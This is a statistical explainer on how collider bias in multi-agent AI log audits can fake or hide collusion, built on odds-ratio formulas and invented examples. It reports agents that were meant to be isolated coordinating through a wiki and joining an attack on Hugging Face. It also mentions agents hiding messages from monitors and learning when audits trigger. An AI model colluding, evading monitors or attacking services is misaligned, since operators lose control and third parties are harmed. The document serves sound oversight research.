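# Collider bias in audits of multi-agent AI logs: false signs of collusion from sorting runs by shared outcomes

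## What auditors look for in multi-agent logs, and how sorting by outcomes misleads them

Collider bias is a statistical error that arises when an analyst sorts or filters records by something that the factors under study helped cause. This can make unrelated causes look connected, or connected causes look independent. Epidemiologists have known about it for decades, notably from studies of hospital patients. It also threatens the newer search for collusion among AI agents, which are programs that use language models to pursue tasks by acting through software tools. Auditors often sort the records by the state of the environment, whether the task succeeded, or whether a monitor raised a flag, all of which the agents' actions help determine. No published study appears to have measured the resulting error directly in multi-agent logs, so the concern rests on causal theory, which applies to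 records of any kind, and on measurements from related fields.

### What a log holds, and why auditors search it

An *episode* is one complete run of a group of agents on one task, together with its log. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists what a platform should record to catch collusion: the messages between agents, with their timestamps and routing; the agents' actions, such as bids, prices and calls to other software; and every read from or write to shared memory. An auditor will usually also want the state of the environment at each step, the result of the task and any flags from monitors.

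Real logs have more gaps. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models found a small German wiki and used it as a message board to share answers to timed research questions. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the public data: 14,591 page revisions, 19,913 events and labels for 3,103 agent identities. One class of event had no page or author, so nobody could link those events to any agent.

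Auditors look for collusion because of incidents like one in July 2026, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion as one of three basic ways multi-agent systems fail, along with miscoordination and conflict.

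Here, *coordination* means dependence between agents' actions that arises from communication, agreement or a shared plan. *Collusion* is coordination toward a goal that the operator or the affected parties did not approve. Most coordination is harmless, and it is often why operators deploy several agents.

Reading the agents' messages sometimes reveals whether they colluded, but agents can hide messages in innocent text or coordinate without exchanging any. Open talk of collusion can also mislead. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited teams of agents on cooperative tasks and found what they call "collusion on paper", where agents planned in text to collude but then often chose non-collusive actions. So auditors also check whether one agent's actions are associated with another's. For yes/no actions, the usual measure is the *odds ratio*. A value of 1 means no association,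 above 1 means the two agents tend to act in the same episodes, and below 1 means each tends to act when the other does not.

### Four reasons why two agents' actions go together

Suppose the odds ratio is far from 1. Leaving luck aside, there are four possible reasons, and only communication or agreement amounts to coordination.

Agents may act alike because of a shared cause. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains that when agents draw on a limited resource, those that randomise independently make uncorrelated choices, while those that apply similar deterministic reasoning to the same history move together and overload the resource, even without an agreement. Idowu and colleagues regard telling coordination from correlation as the fundamental challenge in monitoring. They name shared training data, similar architectures and common features of the environment as sources of false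 signals, and all of these are common causes.

Statisticians call a common cause of two variables a *confounder*. The standard remedy is to *stratify* by it, or *condition on* it, which means analysing the episodes separately for each of its values or keeping only those with one value. Many confounders in agent logs are *pre-interaction variables*, such as the task, the prompt, the base model and the random seed, which take their values before any agent in the episode acts. Stratifying by task is good practice, but careful auditors can make the mistake of stratifying by the task's result because the two look alike.

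The auditor hopes to detect communication or agreement between agents. In such cases, the agents exchange messages, make a deal or follow a shared plan, and this makes their actions depend on each other.

Auditors can easily mistake a mere reaction for coordination as defined above. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes, which the prompt presented to each agent as its own. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one computation, and neither could finish without a number the other had worked out. In one episode, each of the two saved its half, listed the store again, found an entry it lacked and used it. When the researchers gave every agent a private store with the same interface, joint success fell from 49 of 50 episodes to none in one implementation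 and from 47 of 50 to none in the other. This shows that the agents had influenced each other. But no prompt had mentioned other agents, and one agent explained that it wrote its entry to save an intermediate result. Abrahamsson and colleagues use "coordination" to mean any read of another agent's entry. Under the narrower definition above, this is one agent reacting to a trace that another left.

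Their logs also contain reads that influenced nothing. In the same episode, the two remaining agents happened to choose the same name for their entries, and one overwrote the other's. The agent whose entry was overwritten then read back 77 instead of the 52 it had written, judged the stored value incorrect and submitted 52. A simple tally of cross-agent reads would count this accidental read.

The remaining reason lies with the auditor. *Selection bias* is error that arises when the way records were kept or chose is related to what the auditor is studying. Murtuza ran into a version of it in the first analysis of the wiki data, which tested whether pairs of edits made to the same page at nearby times came from different agents more often than chance would allow. The code had already discarded every pair in which one agent made both edits. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore involved two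 different agents, and the test would have returned the same "significant" result (a p-value of about 0.0005) whatever the agents had done. After Murtuza rebuilt the pool of pairs without reference to authorship, the statistic reversed, suggesting single agents editing in long sessions, although the logs also contain plenty of genuine relaying between agents.

That filter selected by author identity, which no edit had caused, so its effect was not collider bias in the strict sense. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) argues that selection can correlate variables that are related only logically, and that the term "collider bias" is therefore too narrow. The objection is fair, but the narrow term fits when auditors sort by outcomes, because agents' actions cause those outcomes.

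If an auditor knows each record's chance of having entered the sample, *inverse probability weighting* can undo the selection. It weights each record by one over that chance, so a record with a one-in-ten chance of being included counts ten times. Collecting more logs in the same way does not fix the problem. A larger sample shrinks associations due to chance, as Hernán and Robins (2024) point out in *Causal Inference*, but it leaves those due to selection in place and makes the auditor more confident in them.

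### Chains, common causes and common effects

A *causal graph* is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, used mainly to decide which variables to adjust for. Almost everything in such a diagram can be broken down into three small patterns, each with a variable in the middle. Hernán and Robins illustrate them with medical examples.

In a chain, one thing causes another through an intermediate step. For example, aspirin reduces the clumping of blood platelets, which reduces heart disease. Aspirin and heart disease are therefore associated, but if aspirin works in no other way, the association disappears among people with the same degree of platelet clumping. Once we know how much someone's platelets clump, knowing whether they take aspirin doesn't help us predict their risk. Agents form a chain when agent A's action determines a message and the message determines agent B's action. An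 auditor who stratifies by the content of the message will find no association between the two actions, even though A's action influenced B's.

In a causal diagram, a common cause has arrows pointing to both of its effects, as in carrying a lighter ← smoking → lung cancer. People who carry lighters get more lung cancer, though lighters do not cause it, and the association disappears if we look only at non-smokers. A shared prompt can link two agents' actions in the same way, and so can a shared plan. Because the arrows are the same in both cases, an auditor must know what the common cause is to tell whether it amounts to coordination.

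A common effect reverses the arrows: gene variant → heart disease ← smoking. The variant and smoking both raise the risk of heart disease, but neither influences the other, and they are unrelated in the whole population. Among heart patients, however, those who lack the variant are more likely to be smokers, since something must have caused their disease. The variable in the middle is called a *collider* because two arrowheads meet there. No association between its causes passes through it unless the analyst conditions on it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) explains that bias can come from conditioning on a collider or from failing to condition on a confounder.

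Selecting on a consequence of the collider causes the same problem. Hernán and Robins extend their example with a diuretic that doctors prescribe after a diagnosis of heart disease. Restricting the study to people who take the diuretic also links the gene variant to smoking, even though both affect the prescription only through the disease.

### How independent agents come to look like partners

A garage repairs cars that will not start, some because of a flat battery and others because of an empty tank. Among all the cars in town, the two faults are unrelated. In the garage's records, however, cars with fuel nearly always have flat batteries, because an empty tank can't explain why they failed to start. A reader who forgot that the records cover only cars that would not start might conclude that petrol drains batteries.

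In an invented example, two agents share a server, and each decides independently and at random whether to run a heavy job. Over 400 episodes, each of the four combinations occurs 100 times. The server slows down whenever at least one agent runs a heavy job, and a monitor then flags the episode. The auditor opens only the 300 flagged episodes. In the 100 where agent A held back, agent B always ran its job. In the 200 where A ran its job, B ran its own in only half. This looks like turn-taking, a pattern that would interest a cartel investigator. The 100 unopened episodes, in which neither agent ran a job, would clear the agents, because including them shows that B ran its job half the time whether or not A did.

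The same filter can hide real collusion. Suppose the agents agree to act together, and both run heavy jobs in 150 episodes, neither does in 150, and each does so alone in 50. Over all 400 episodes, agent B runs its job 75% of the time when agent A does and 25% of the time when A does not. Among the flagged episodes, B still runs its job 75% of the time when A does, but 100% of the time when A does not, so the agents appear to avoid each other.

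### Three shared outcomes that auditors sort by

A *shared outcome* is anything that two or more agents' actions jointly cause. Three kinds matter most in audits, and auditors sort runs by each of them to answer a sensible question.

Auditors may group episodes by an environment state, such as a market price, the length of a queue, or the contents of a shared folder. For example, an auditor might ask whether two sellers held back together when the price was already high. Both sellers respond to the price, so the auditor compares episodes with the same price to remove a common cause. But if the sellers' earlier actions set that price, it is also a collider.

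An auditor may also look at the runs that succeeded and ask whether the agents divided the labour in a way that required a plan. Failed runs seem like noise, so the auditor drops them. The closest measurement of the effect such a filter can have comes from single models. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) studied tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The tester edits a step in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks with the model GLM-5.3, keeping only the tasks that the model originally answered correctly raised the measured rate by 7.4 percentage points. The rate was also higher with this filter in all four model deployments they tried.

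That result is a reason for caution about filtering by success, but it is weaker evidence for collider bias in particular. Pan and Pan distinguish two ways the gap could arise. Difficulty is a common cause, since hard tasks lower both correctness and the response to edits. Correctness is also a collider, because a model can reach the right answer by its written reasoning or by a shortcut. Their detector found no shortcuts in the main runs. Differences in the number of operations, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 42.8% of the gap on GLM-5.3, and the rest is unexplained. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes a parallel closer to agent logs, though again without a team of agents, in which an agent's stored memory can acquire collider bias when storing an entry depends on whether it reached a target outcome.

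Incident flags are probably the most tempting filter, because auditors don't have time to read every run and naturally ask whether the agents in the flagged ones were working together. A flag is usually a consequence of the harm it reports, so sorting by flags has the same effect as sorting by the harm itself. Idowu and colleagues recommend that platforms supplement audits triggered by monitoring thresholds with audits of random samples, so that agents cannot learn when to behave. More importantly for collider bias, the outcome doesn't affect which episodes the auditor reads in a random audit.

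### Two questions that auditors confuse

The questions "Do these agents coordinate in general?" and "What happened in this incident?" require different evidence, even though the second sounds like a narrower version of the first.

Courts are familiar with this distinction. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a case in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to establish a general claim, that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and a specific one, that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not established the general claim for the three lower doses, left it open for the highest dose, and found the specific claim unproven in the individual cases put forward for closer attention.

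For agents, the general question concerns a tendency across all episodes, including uneventful ones, so sorting by a shared outcome can invalidate the answer. The incident question concerns a single episode, which auditors can reasonably choose because something went wrong in it. Wijk and colleagues could establish that agents had organised an attack because they had the messages and over a thousand transcripts. But their count of about 700 out of roughly 1,200 agents does not give the rate at which agents join attacks, because those 1,200 were the ones that had found the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

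When auditors investigate a single server outage and find that agent A did nothing, they are right to suspect agent B. But if they collect two hundred such incidents and notice that one agent was busy whenever the other was idle, they would be wrong to infer from this pattern that the two agents were colluding.

A sound answer to the general question also does not settle a particular case. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) observes that epidemiologists who testify about individual responsibility can describe only how groups behave, which is at best indirectly relevant to the person in court. An auditor who has shown, from a random sample of episodes, that two agents often coordinate still has to search the log of the disputed episode for the message, the agreement or the plan.

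## How large the false signal is and which way it points

When an agent either takes an action or doesn't, a short formula gives the exact error from looking only at flagged episodes. Epidemiologists use it when both the exposure and the disease affect who enters the sample. It follows from simple counting, so it applies equally to agents. The agent examples below are invented.

### Counting the flagged episodes

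Suppose agents A and B can each take some risky action, such as deleting files without asking. Every episode falls into one of four groups: both act (n11 episodes), only A acts (n10), only B acts (n01), or neither acts (n00). The odds ratio over all episodes is (n11 × n00) / (n10 × n01).

Now let p11 be the chance of a flag when both act, and define p10, p01 and p00 in the same way for the other groups. On average, the flagged pile contains n11 × p11 episodes from the first group, n10 × p10 from the second, and so on. Putting these numbers into the odds ratio and collecting the chances gives:

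**Odds ratio among flagged episodes = true odds ratio × (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01)**

An unflagged episode is one that escaped a flag, so the matching formula replaces each p with 1 − p:

**Odds ratio among unflagged episodes = true odds ratio × ((1 − p11) × (1 − p00)) / ((1 − p10) × (1 − p01))**

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, prove the result for independent causes and note that it also holds when the causes are already associated. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give a short proof of the flagged version.

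Consider 10,000 episodes in which each agent acts independently with a chance of 0.2. The monitor rarely raises a flag unless both agents act.

| | All episodes | Chance of a flag | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both act | 400 | 0.80 | 320 | 80 |
| Only A acts | 1,600 | 0.05 | 80 | 1,520 |
| Only B acts | 1,600 | 0.05 | 80 | 1,520 |
| Neither acts | 6,400 | 0.02 | 128 | 6,272 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 608 | 9,392 |
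| Odds ratio | 1 | | 6.4 | 0.22 |

In the flagged episodes, B acts 80% of the time when A does and 38% of the time when A does not. An auditor who read only those 608 logs would see what looks like cooperation, even though the two agents act independently. A significance test would not reveal the mistake, because the association is almost ten standard errors from zero. In the unflagged episodes, the same agents seem to avoid acting together.

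A more careful auditor might analyse both piles and combine the results, usually with the Mantel-Haenszel estimate, a weighted average of the odds ratios in the separate groups. This works well when the grouping variable is a confounder. Here the estimate "adjusted for the flag" is 0.47, which is wrong and points in the opposite direction from the flagged pile's odds ratio. Counting all 10,000 episodes together gives the right answer.

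Comparing the two piles does not show whether the agents colluded either. The true odds ratio appears in both formulas, so it cancels when 6.4 is divided by 0.22. The result, about 29, depends only on how the monitor responds to the two actions and would be the same whether or not the agents were colluding. An auditor might wrongly report it as evidence that coordination is 29 times stronger in the episodes that went wrong.

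The formula doesn't depend on how often each agent acts either, which is one reason to prefer the odds ratio to other measures here. Reading only a random tenth of the flagged episodes also leaves the formula's result unchanged, because it multiplies all four chances by 0.1, which cancels.

### When the error imitates collusion and when it hides it

The direction of the error depends on whether the two actions together raise the chance of a flag by more or less than the product of their separate effects. In the example, one action alone raises the chance from 2% to 5%, a factor of 2.5. If the effects multiplied, both actions together would raise it by a factor of 6.25, but they raise it by a factor of 40. The false odds ratio is 40 divided by 6.25, or 6.4.

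Suppose instead that either action alone raises the chance of a flag from 2% to 80%, a factor of 40, and that adding the second makes no difference. The odds ratio among flagged episodes is the actual factor for both actions together, 40, divided by the 1,600 (40 × 40) that multiplying their separate effects would give, or 0.025. In these episodes, B acts 20% of the time when A does and 91% of the time when A does not.

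Looking only at flagged episodes creates no false signal if each action doubles the chance of a flag and the two together quadruple it. The table compares the three monitors for the same independent agents.

| Monitor | p11 | p10 and p01 | p00 | Flagged | Unflagged | "Adjusted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly needs both actions | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 6.4 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Either action suffices | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 4.9 | 0.15 |
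| Effects multiply | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Even the third monitor leaves a small error in the unflagged pile. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if both actions affect the flag, at least one of the two piles must be biased. For both to be unbiased, p11 and p00 would need to have the same product and the same sum as p10 and p01. Two pairs of numbers with the same sum and product are the same pair, so one of the actions would have no effect on the flag.

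Selecting runs by a shared outcome that needs both agents therefore tends to make them look as if they colluded. A data leak might require one agent to read a protected file and another to send it out, or a price might rise only when two sellers hold back together. In the extreme case, the outcome never happens unless both agents act, so both act in every flagged episode and the odds ratio is undefined. The flagged episodes would look the same if the agents' actions had coincided by chance.

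Selecting episodes by an outcome that either agent can cause alone, like the slow server in the earlier example, makes the agents appear to take turns and can hide real collusion. If two agents acted together often enough to have a true odds ratio of 40, the second monitor would multiply it by 0.025, and the flagged episodes would show an odds ratio of 1, as if the agents were independent. The first monitor would also make agents look independent if they deliberately avoided acting together and had a true odds ratio of 0.16.

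Only a strong joint effect produces a false sign of collusion among flagged episodes. If the background chance of a flag is 2% and each action adds ten percentage points, the chance with both actions is 22%. The formula then gives 0.31, so additive effects still look like turn-taking.

The false-alarm rate matters because p00 multiplies the whole expression. If engineers improve the first monitor so that it flags 0.1% of quiet episodes instead of 2%, and change nothing else, the odds ratio among flagged episodes falls from 6.4 to 0.32. The agents now seem to avoid each other, although their behavior is the same. An auditor who compares flagged logs from before and after the upgrade could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agents had stopped colluding.

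Nguyen and colleagues derive more general rules for the sign of the bias. When both actions change the probability of the outcome in the same direction, the bias is negative in at least one outcome group. When they change it in opposite directions, the bias is positive in at least one group. Opposite effects are common in teams where one agent checks another's work. Suppose agent A sometimes rewrites code and agent B sometimes runs tests, each at random. The task fails 50% of the time after an untested rewrite, 10% after a tested one, 10% with neither and 5% with tests alone. Among successful episodes, the odds ratio between rewriting and testing is 1.7, so B appears to run tests in response to A's rewrites.

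If the effect of one agent's action reverses depending on the other's, sorting runs by outcome biases the correlation between their actions upwards in one group and downwards in the other. For example, suppose a task succeeds only if exactly one of two agents takes a particular role. Even if both agents choose by tossing a coin, they will appear to divide the labour in successful runs and to copy each other in failed ones.

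Regression does not avoid the problem. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when both actions raise the chance of a flag, a linear regression of B's action on A's action and the flag always has a negative bias. With the first monitor, B would appear about nine percentage points less likely to act when A acts. This is why the "adjusted" figures in the table are below 1 for both the monitor that makes the agents appear to collude and the one that makes them appear to take turns.

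Jiang and Ding show that if both factors raise the chance of selection, and their joint effect is no more than additive or multiplicative, the odds ratio in the selected records is a lower bound on the true one. They apply this to a study of sudden infant death in which the odds ratio between antibiotic use in pregnancy and the deaths was 1.42. If both made a family more likely to enter the study, and their joint effect met this condition, the true odds ratio is at least 1.42. By the same reasoning, an odds ratio above 1 among episodes flagged by a monitor that either agent's action alone can trigger is evidence that the two agents' actions are associated, though a shared prompt could still be the cause.

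The hospital examples that the statistician Joseph Berkson published in 1946 include false associations in both directions. Nguyen and colleagues adapt two of these examples, using a population of ten million in which diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are unrelated. Among hospital patients, the odds ratio between the diseases is 1.50 with one set of admission rates and 0.31 with another. In the first case, fewer than 1% of people in any group enter the hospital sample, so a low selection rate does not prevent the error.

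### Graded effort and auction wins

Agent logs often record amounts, such as computing time or the number of steps an agent takes. Suppose two agents' efforts are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The task succeeds when the sum of their efforts is positive, and the auditor keeps only successful episodes. In those episodes, the correlation between the efforts is about −0.47.

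This follows from the sum and difference of the two efforts. If the efforts are independent normal variables with equal variance, their sum and difference are also independent of each other and have equal variance. Keeping only positive sums reduces the variance of the sum to 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of its original value and doesn't change the variance of the difference. The correlation between the efforts is the variance of the sum minus the variance of the difference, divided by the total of the two variances. This gives (0.36 − 1) / (0.36 + 1), or about −0.47.

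By symmetry, the failed episodes have the same correlation, even though the correlation over all episodes is zero. A stricter filter makes the correlation more negative, about −0.71 if the auditor studies only the top tenth of episodes by total effort. An auditor who wanted to learn from the best runs might conclude that these agents had agreed on who would work hard and who would rest.

The false signal can be even stronger in auctions. Suppose ten equally strong bidders compete and each round has one winner, effectively chosen at random. Over all rounds, the correlation between bidder A winning and bidder B winning is about −0.11, because they can't both win. If an audit keeps only the rounds that one of these two won, A wins exactly when B loses, so the correlation is −1. In a simple tally this looks like bid rotation, where cartel members take turns to win. The order of the wins is more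 informative. If the rounds are independent, the filtered sequence of winners looks like a series of coin tosses. Strict alternation would need another explanation, which might be collusion or a recent winner having no capacity left.

### The error as an interaction

Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Whether they interact depends on the scale used to measure the effects. Effects that multiply, as with the third monitor, show no interaction on a logarithmic scale, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition.

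Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, use this to extend the formula beyond yes/no actions. They write the logarithm of the chance of selection as

**log P(selected) = δ0 + δ1X + δ2Y + δ3XY**

where X and Y are the two quantities under study and δ3 measures their interaction. For yes/no actions, δ3 is simply the logarithm of the factor (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01). With the first monitor it is the logarithm of 6.4, or about 1.86. In a logistic regression, the standard model for a yes/no result, selection shifts the coefficient of X by exactly δ3. The separate effects δ1 and δ2 can be as large as one likes without adding to the error.

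The same holds in Poisson regression, which might suit counts such as the number of messages an agent sends. In linear regression with normally distributed errors, the shift is δ3 times the variance that the model leaves unexplained, so noisier behaviour produces a larger shift. An interaction of 0.1 moves the slope by 0.1 if that variance is 1, and by 0.4 if it is 4.

A risk ratio compares the chance that B acts when A does with the chance when A does not, and many readers find it easier to understand than an odds ratio. However, Gkatzionis and colleagues show that its bias also depends on δ2, so it can be biased even without an interaction. Suppose B acts 60% of the time when A does and 20% of the time otherwise, which gives a risk ratio of 3 and an odds ratio of 6. Among episodes flagged by the monitor whose effects multiply, these rates become 75% and 33%. The odds ratio is still 6, but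 the risk ratio falls to 2.25. If the agents are independent, this monitor biases neither measure.

Real monitors may not follow the log-additive equation, so Gkatzionis and colleagues ran simulations of ten million individuals each with three other selection rules: a logistic model, a probit model (similar, but based on the normal curve), and a rule that selected cases with either very high or very low scores. They tested each rule with yes/no, continuous and count outcomes. The interaction in the true selection rule predicted the error poorly, and some bias remained even when that interaction was zero. But when they fitted the log-additive equation, its estimated interaction closely matched the error if X was a yes/no variable, though not if X was normally distributed.

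For two yes/no actions, this agreement is expected because the equation's four coefficients can always fit the four probabilities exactly. The simulations are more informative about continuous and count outcomes, where the equation can be wrong. They also show that, for a given selection rule, selecting a smaller share of the records usually makes the error larger. This matters for audits because monitors more typically flag 10% of episodes than half.

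Knowing that two factors each affect selection is not enough to tell whether selection will create a clear false association between them. Gkatzionis and colleagues tested this with data from a British study that recruited pregnant women in the early 1990s and followed their children. A child's sex should have almost no relation to the mother's education or smoking. By age 20, 36% of daughters but only 22% of sons returned a questionnaire, and all six of the mothers' traits that the researchers examined also predicted a return. The researchers found clear false associations with sex only for education and smoking, the two traits that interacted with sex in predicting a return. The coefficient for education shifted by 0.134, close to the estimated interaction of 0.133. The mother's age was also strongly related to who responded, but its coefficient shifted by only 0.015.

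An auditor who finds that both agents' actions raise the chance of a flag therefore has reason to worry about bias but does not yet know how large it is. Gkatzionis and colleagues also warn that analysts who correct for selection by inverse probability weighting often estimate the chance of selection with a logistic model that leaves out interactions. These analysts are assuming in advance that the bias is small.

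### How geneticists use the same formula

Geneticists sometimes want to measure the quantity that auditors regard as an error. For example, they may want to know whether a gene variant makes smoking more dangerous, which is a question about interaction. In the *case-only design*, they study only people who have the disease and calculate the odds ratio between the variant and smoking. If the two are independent in the population, the true odds ratio is 1, so any departure from 1 among people with the disease reflects the interaction. Jiang and Ding note that the identity behind this method also describes selection bias.

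*Non‐hierarchical logistic models and case‐only designs for assessing susceptibility* (1994) introduced the case-only design for rare diseases and independent factors, and found that it is more precise under those conditions than using the full data. *The case-only design is a powerful approach to detect interactions* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a disease that affects 1% of people. With 10,000 patients, the case-only design detected a modest interaction 93% of the time, compared with 56% for a standard design that added 10,000 healthy people.

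Auditors and geneticists face one equation with two unknowns, the true association and the interaction. Geneticists assume there is no true association so that they can estimate the interaction. This is often reasonable, since people don't choose their genes. Outside genetics the assumption is harder to defend, and *Causal Inference with Case-Only Studies in Injury Epidemiology Research* warns that without it the odds ratio from a case-only study cannot be interpreted. An auditor can't assume that the agents are independent, because that is what the audit is trying to find out. The auditor must instead learn how the two actions affect the flag, for instance by sampling unflagged episodes.

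Geneticists can check their assumption by looking at people without the disease. *The Challenge of Gene-Environment Interaction* lists the odds ratio among these controls as a measure of whether the two factors are independent in the population. An auditor could similarly compute the odds ratio among unflagged episodes, assuming that they resemble the whole. This fails badly with the first monitor, which leaves 94% of episodes unflagged but flags 80% of those in which both agents acted. As a result, the odds ratio among unflagged episodes is 0.22 instead of 1. The check works only if flags are rare in each of the four groups, not just overall.

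Dong and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested the rare-disease assumption. They simulated data with no interaction on the odds scale and used a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time. For diseases affecting under 4% of people, the false alarm rate was usually close to 5%. But when the gene and the exposure both had strong effects, it reached 14% even for a disease affecting 1% of people. False alarms also rose with more data, from 5.0% with 2,500 patients to 5.8% with 50,000, when the effects were weaker and the disease affected 4% of people.

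### Flags that only report the harm

So far, the flag has depended directly on the agents' actions. In practice, the actions usually cause some harm, which an imperfect monitor then detects. As with the diuretic in the heart-disease example, sorting runs by the flag still statistically links the agents' actions, because a flag is evidence of the harm.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that the original formula still applies if we put in the chance of a flag for each pair of actions. Suppose the chances in the first example now describe actual harm, and a monitor flags 70% of harmful episodes and 5% of harmless ones. The chance of a flag is then 0.57 when both agents act, 0.0825 when only one does and 0.063 when neither does. The odds ratio is 5.3 among flagged episodes, compared with 6.4 among harmful ones. If either agent can cause the harm, the odds ratio is 0.11 among flagged episodes, compared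 with 0.025 among harmful ones.

In these two cases the monitor's mistakes reduce the bias, but they can also create it. When the two effects on harm multiply exactly, sorting by harm produces no bias among harmful episodes, but sorting by this monitor's flags gives an odds ratio of 1.12. The mistakes can also reverse the bias. If quiet episodes cause harm only 0.1% of the time, the odds ratio in the first example is 0.32 among harmful episodes and 4.2 among flagged ones. The agents are still independent, but an auditor who knew exactly which episodes were harmful would suspect turn-taking, while one who relied on the monitor's flags would suspect collusion.

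The logged action may also be only a sign of the one that matters. Suppose an agent usually checks the free disk space before it runs a heavy job, and the log records the check but not the job. Nguyen and colleagues show that when a check stands in for a job, the false association, measured as covariance (how far two quantities vary together), is multiplied by the difference between how often the agent makes the check with a heavy job and without one. If each agent makes the check in 70% of episodes with a heavy job and 20% of those without, that difference is 0.5. The false covariance between one agent's checks and the other's jobs is then half as large as that between their jobs, and the false covariance between the two agents' checks is a quarter as large.

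Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, also expect less bias when the variables under study do not directly cause the collider. When both variables are linked to the collider only through other causes, they report that the bias is typically below 5% but can reach 10% to 25% if those causes interact or are very common.

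## Environment states that agents both create and respond to

An incident flag usually comes after the agents have finished, but many shared outcomes come earlier and affect what the agents do next. One example is a market price that two sellers both set and respond to. The state between two rounds is a common effect of the agents' first actions and a common cause of their second actions. Adjusting for it removes the correlation it causes between the second actions, but can create a spurious correlation between the first actions.

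Stored memory can be a source of collider bias, as noted earlier, and its relationship with an agent's actions can also be confounded. *The Trap of Trajectory* gives the example of an agent doing household tasks. If the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves past runs that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The retrieved text and the action are correlated because the task causes both.

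### Two routes between the second actions

Suppose agents A and B each act twice and never communicate. Each has a private trait, such as a habit, that influences both of its actions. Two routes in the causal graph matter most:

- **Shared reaction:** A's second action ← state → B's second action
- **Private traits:** A's second action ← A's trait → A's first action → state ← B's first action ← B's trait → B's second action

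If the auditor ignores the state, the agents' second actions are correlated because both agents react to it. For example, two sellers may both cut prices after a week of poor sales without any agreement. Stratifying by the state removes this source of correlation but introduces another through the agents' private traits, because the state is a collider influenced by both traits. Among episodes with the same state, A's trait carries information about B's.

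The auditor can close both routes by conditioning on the state and both agents' first actions. A's trait affects the state only through A's first action, so once the auditor knows that action, the state gives no further information about the trait.

### Independent habits that look like an agreement

In an invented example, two coding agents work on the same project, and each names its files in style 0 or style 1. A separate fair coin toss sets each agent's usual style for the whole episode, and the agent uses that style 90% of the time. After each agent has named one file, the log records only whether the two styles matched. Each agent then names a second file.

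Over all episodes, the second names agree 50% of the time, as expected from separate coin flips. They agree about 70% of the time in episodes where the first names matched and about 30% of the time in the rest, even though the agents did not coordinate.

The 70% depends on how often agents in matched episodes have the same habit. If the habits are the same, the first names match when both agents follow their habit or both depart from it, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the habits differ, the first names match with probability 0.18. The two cases are equally common beforehand, so the agents have the same habit in 82% of matched episodes. Across all matched episodes, the second names agree with probability 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.70.

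So far the agents have not reacted to the state. Now suppose each agent reacts to it in a random half of its second choices, picking style 1 after a match and style 0 after a mismatch. In the other half, it follows its habit as before. The table gives the odds ratio between the agents' second choices with and without this reaction.

| Episodes compared | Agents follow habits only | Agents also react to the state |
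|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 1 | 2.8 |
| First names matched | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| First names differed | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Same first name from A and same first name from B | 1 | 1 |

In the version where agents react to the state, ignoring the state gives a false positive, and stratifying by it gives two more errors in opposite directions. Only the analysis in the last row gives the right answer in both versions.

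Averaging the two strata would give 1 in both versions, but only because the coins are fair, which makes the errors cancel. If each agent's coin instead picked style 1 four times in five and the agents followed only their habits, the Mantel-Haenszel estimate would be 0.78.

Even in the last row, the agents' second names often agree. If both agents chose style 1 at first, each chooses it again with probability 0.82, so their second names agree about 70% of the time. But within that group, knowing A's second choice does not help predict B's. An auditor who counts agreements instead of computing an association could therefore be misled even after conditioning on the right variables. The false association appears when an auditor pools these episodes with those in which both agents chose style 0.

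### Why the full history restores independence

The last row of the table is a case of a general result. Suppose the agents' private traits start out independent, and each agent chooses its actions using only its own trait, the logged history and its own private randomness. The probability of any combination of traits and history is then a product of three parts:

**P(A's trait, B's trait, history) = A's part × B's part × the environment's part**

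A's part is the probability of A's trait, multiplied for each round by the probability that an agent with that trait would take the action A took, given the history up to then. B's part has the same form. The environment's part is the probability of each new state given the earlier states and actions, and it doesn't depend on either trait.

Once the history is fixed, the environment's part is a constant, and each agent's part depends only on that agent's trait. Dividing by the total probability of the history leaves a belief about A's trait multiplied by a belief about B's, so the traits are independent given the history. If the agents act simultaneously, their next actions are also independent given the history, because each action depends only on that agent's trait, the history and private randomness.

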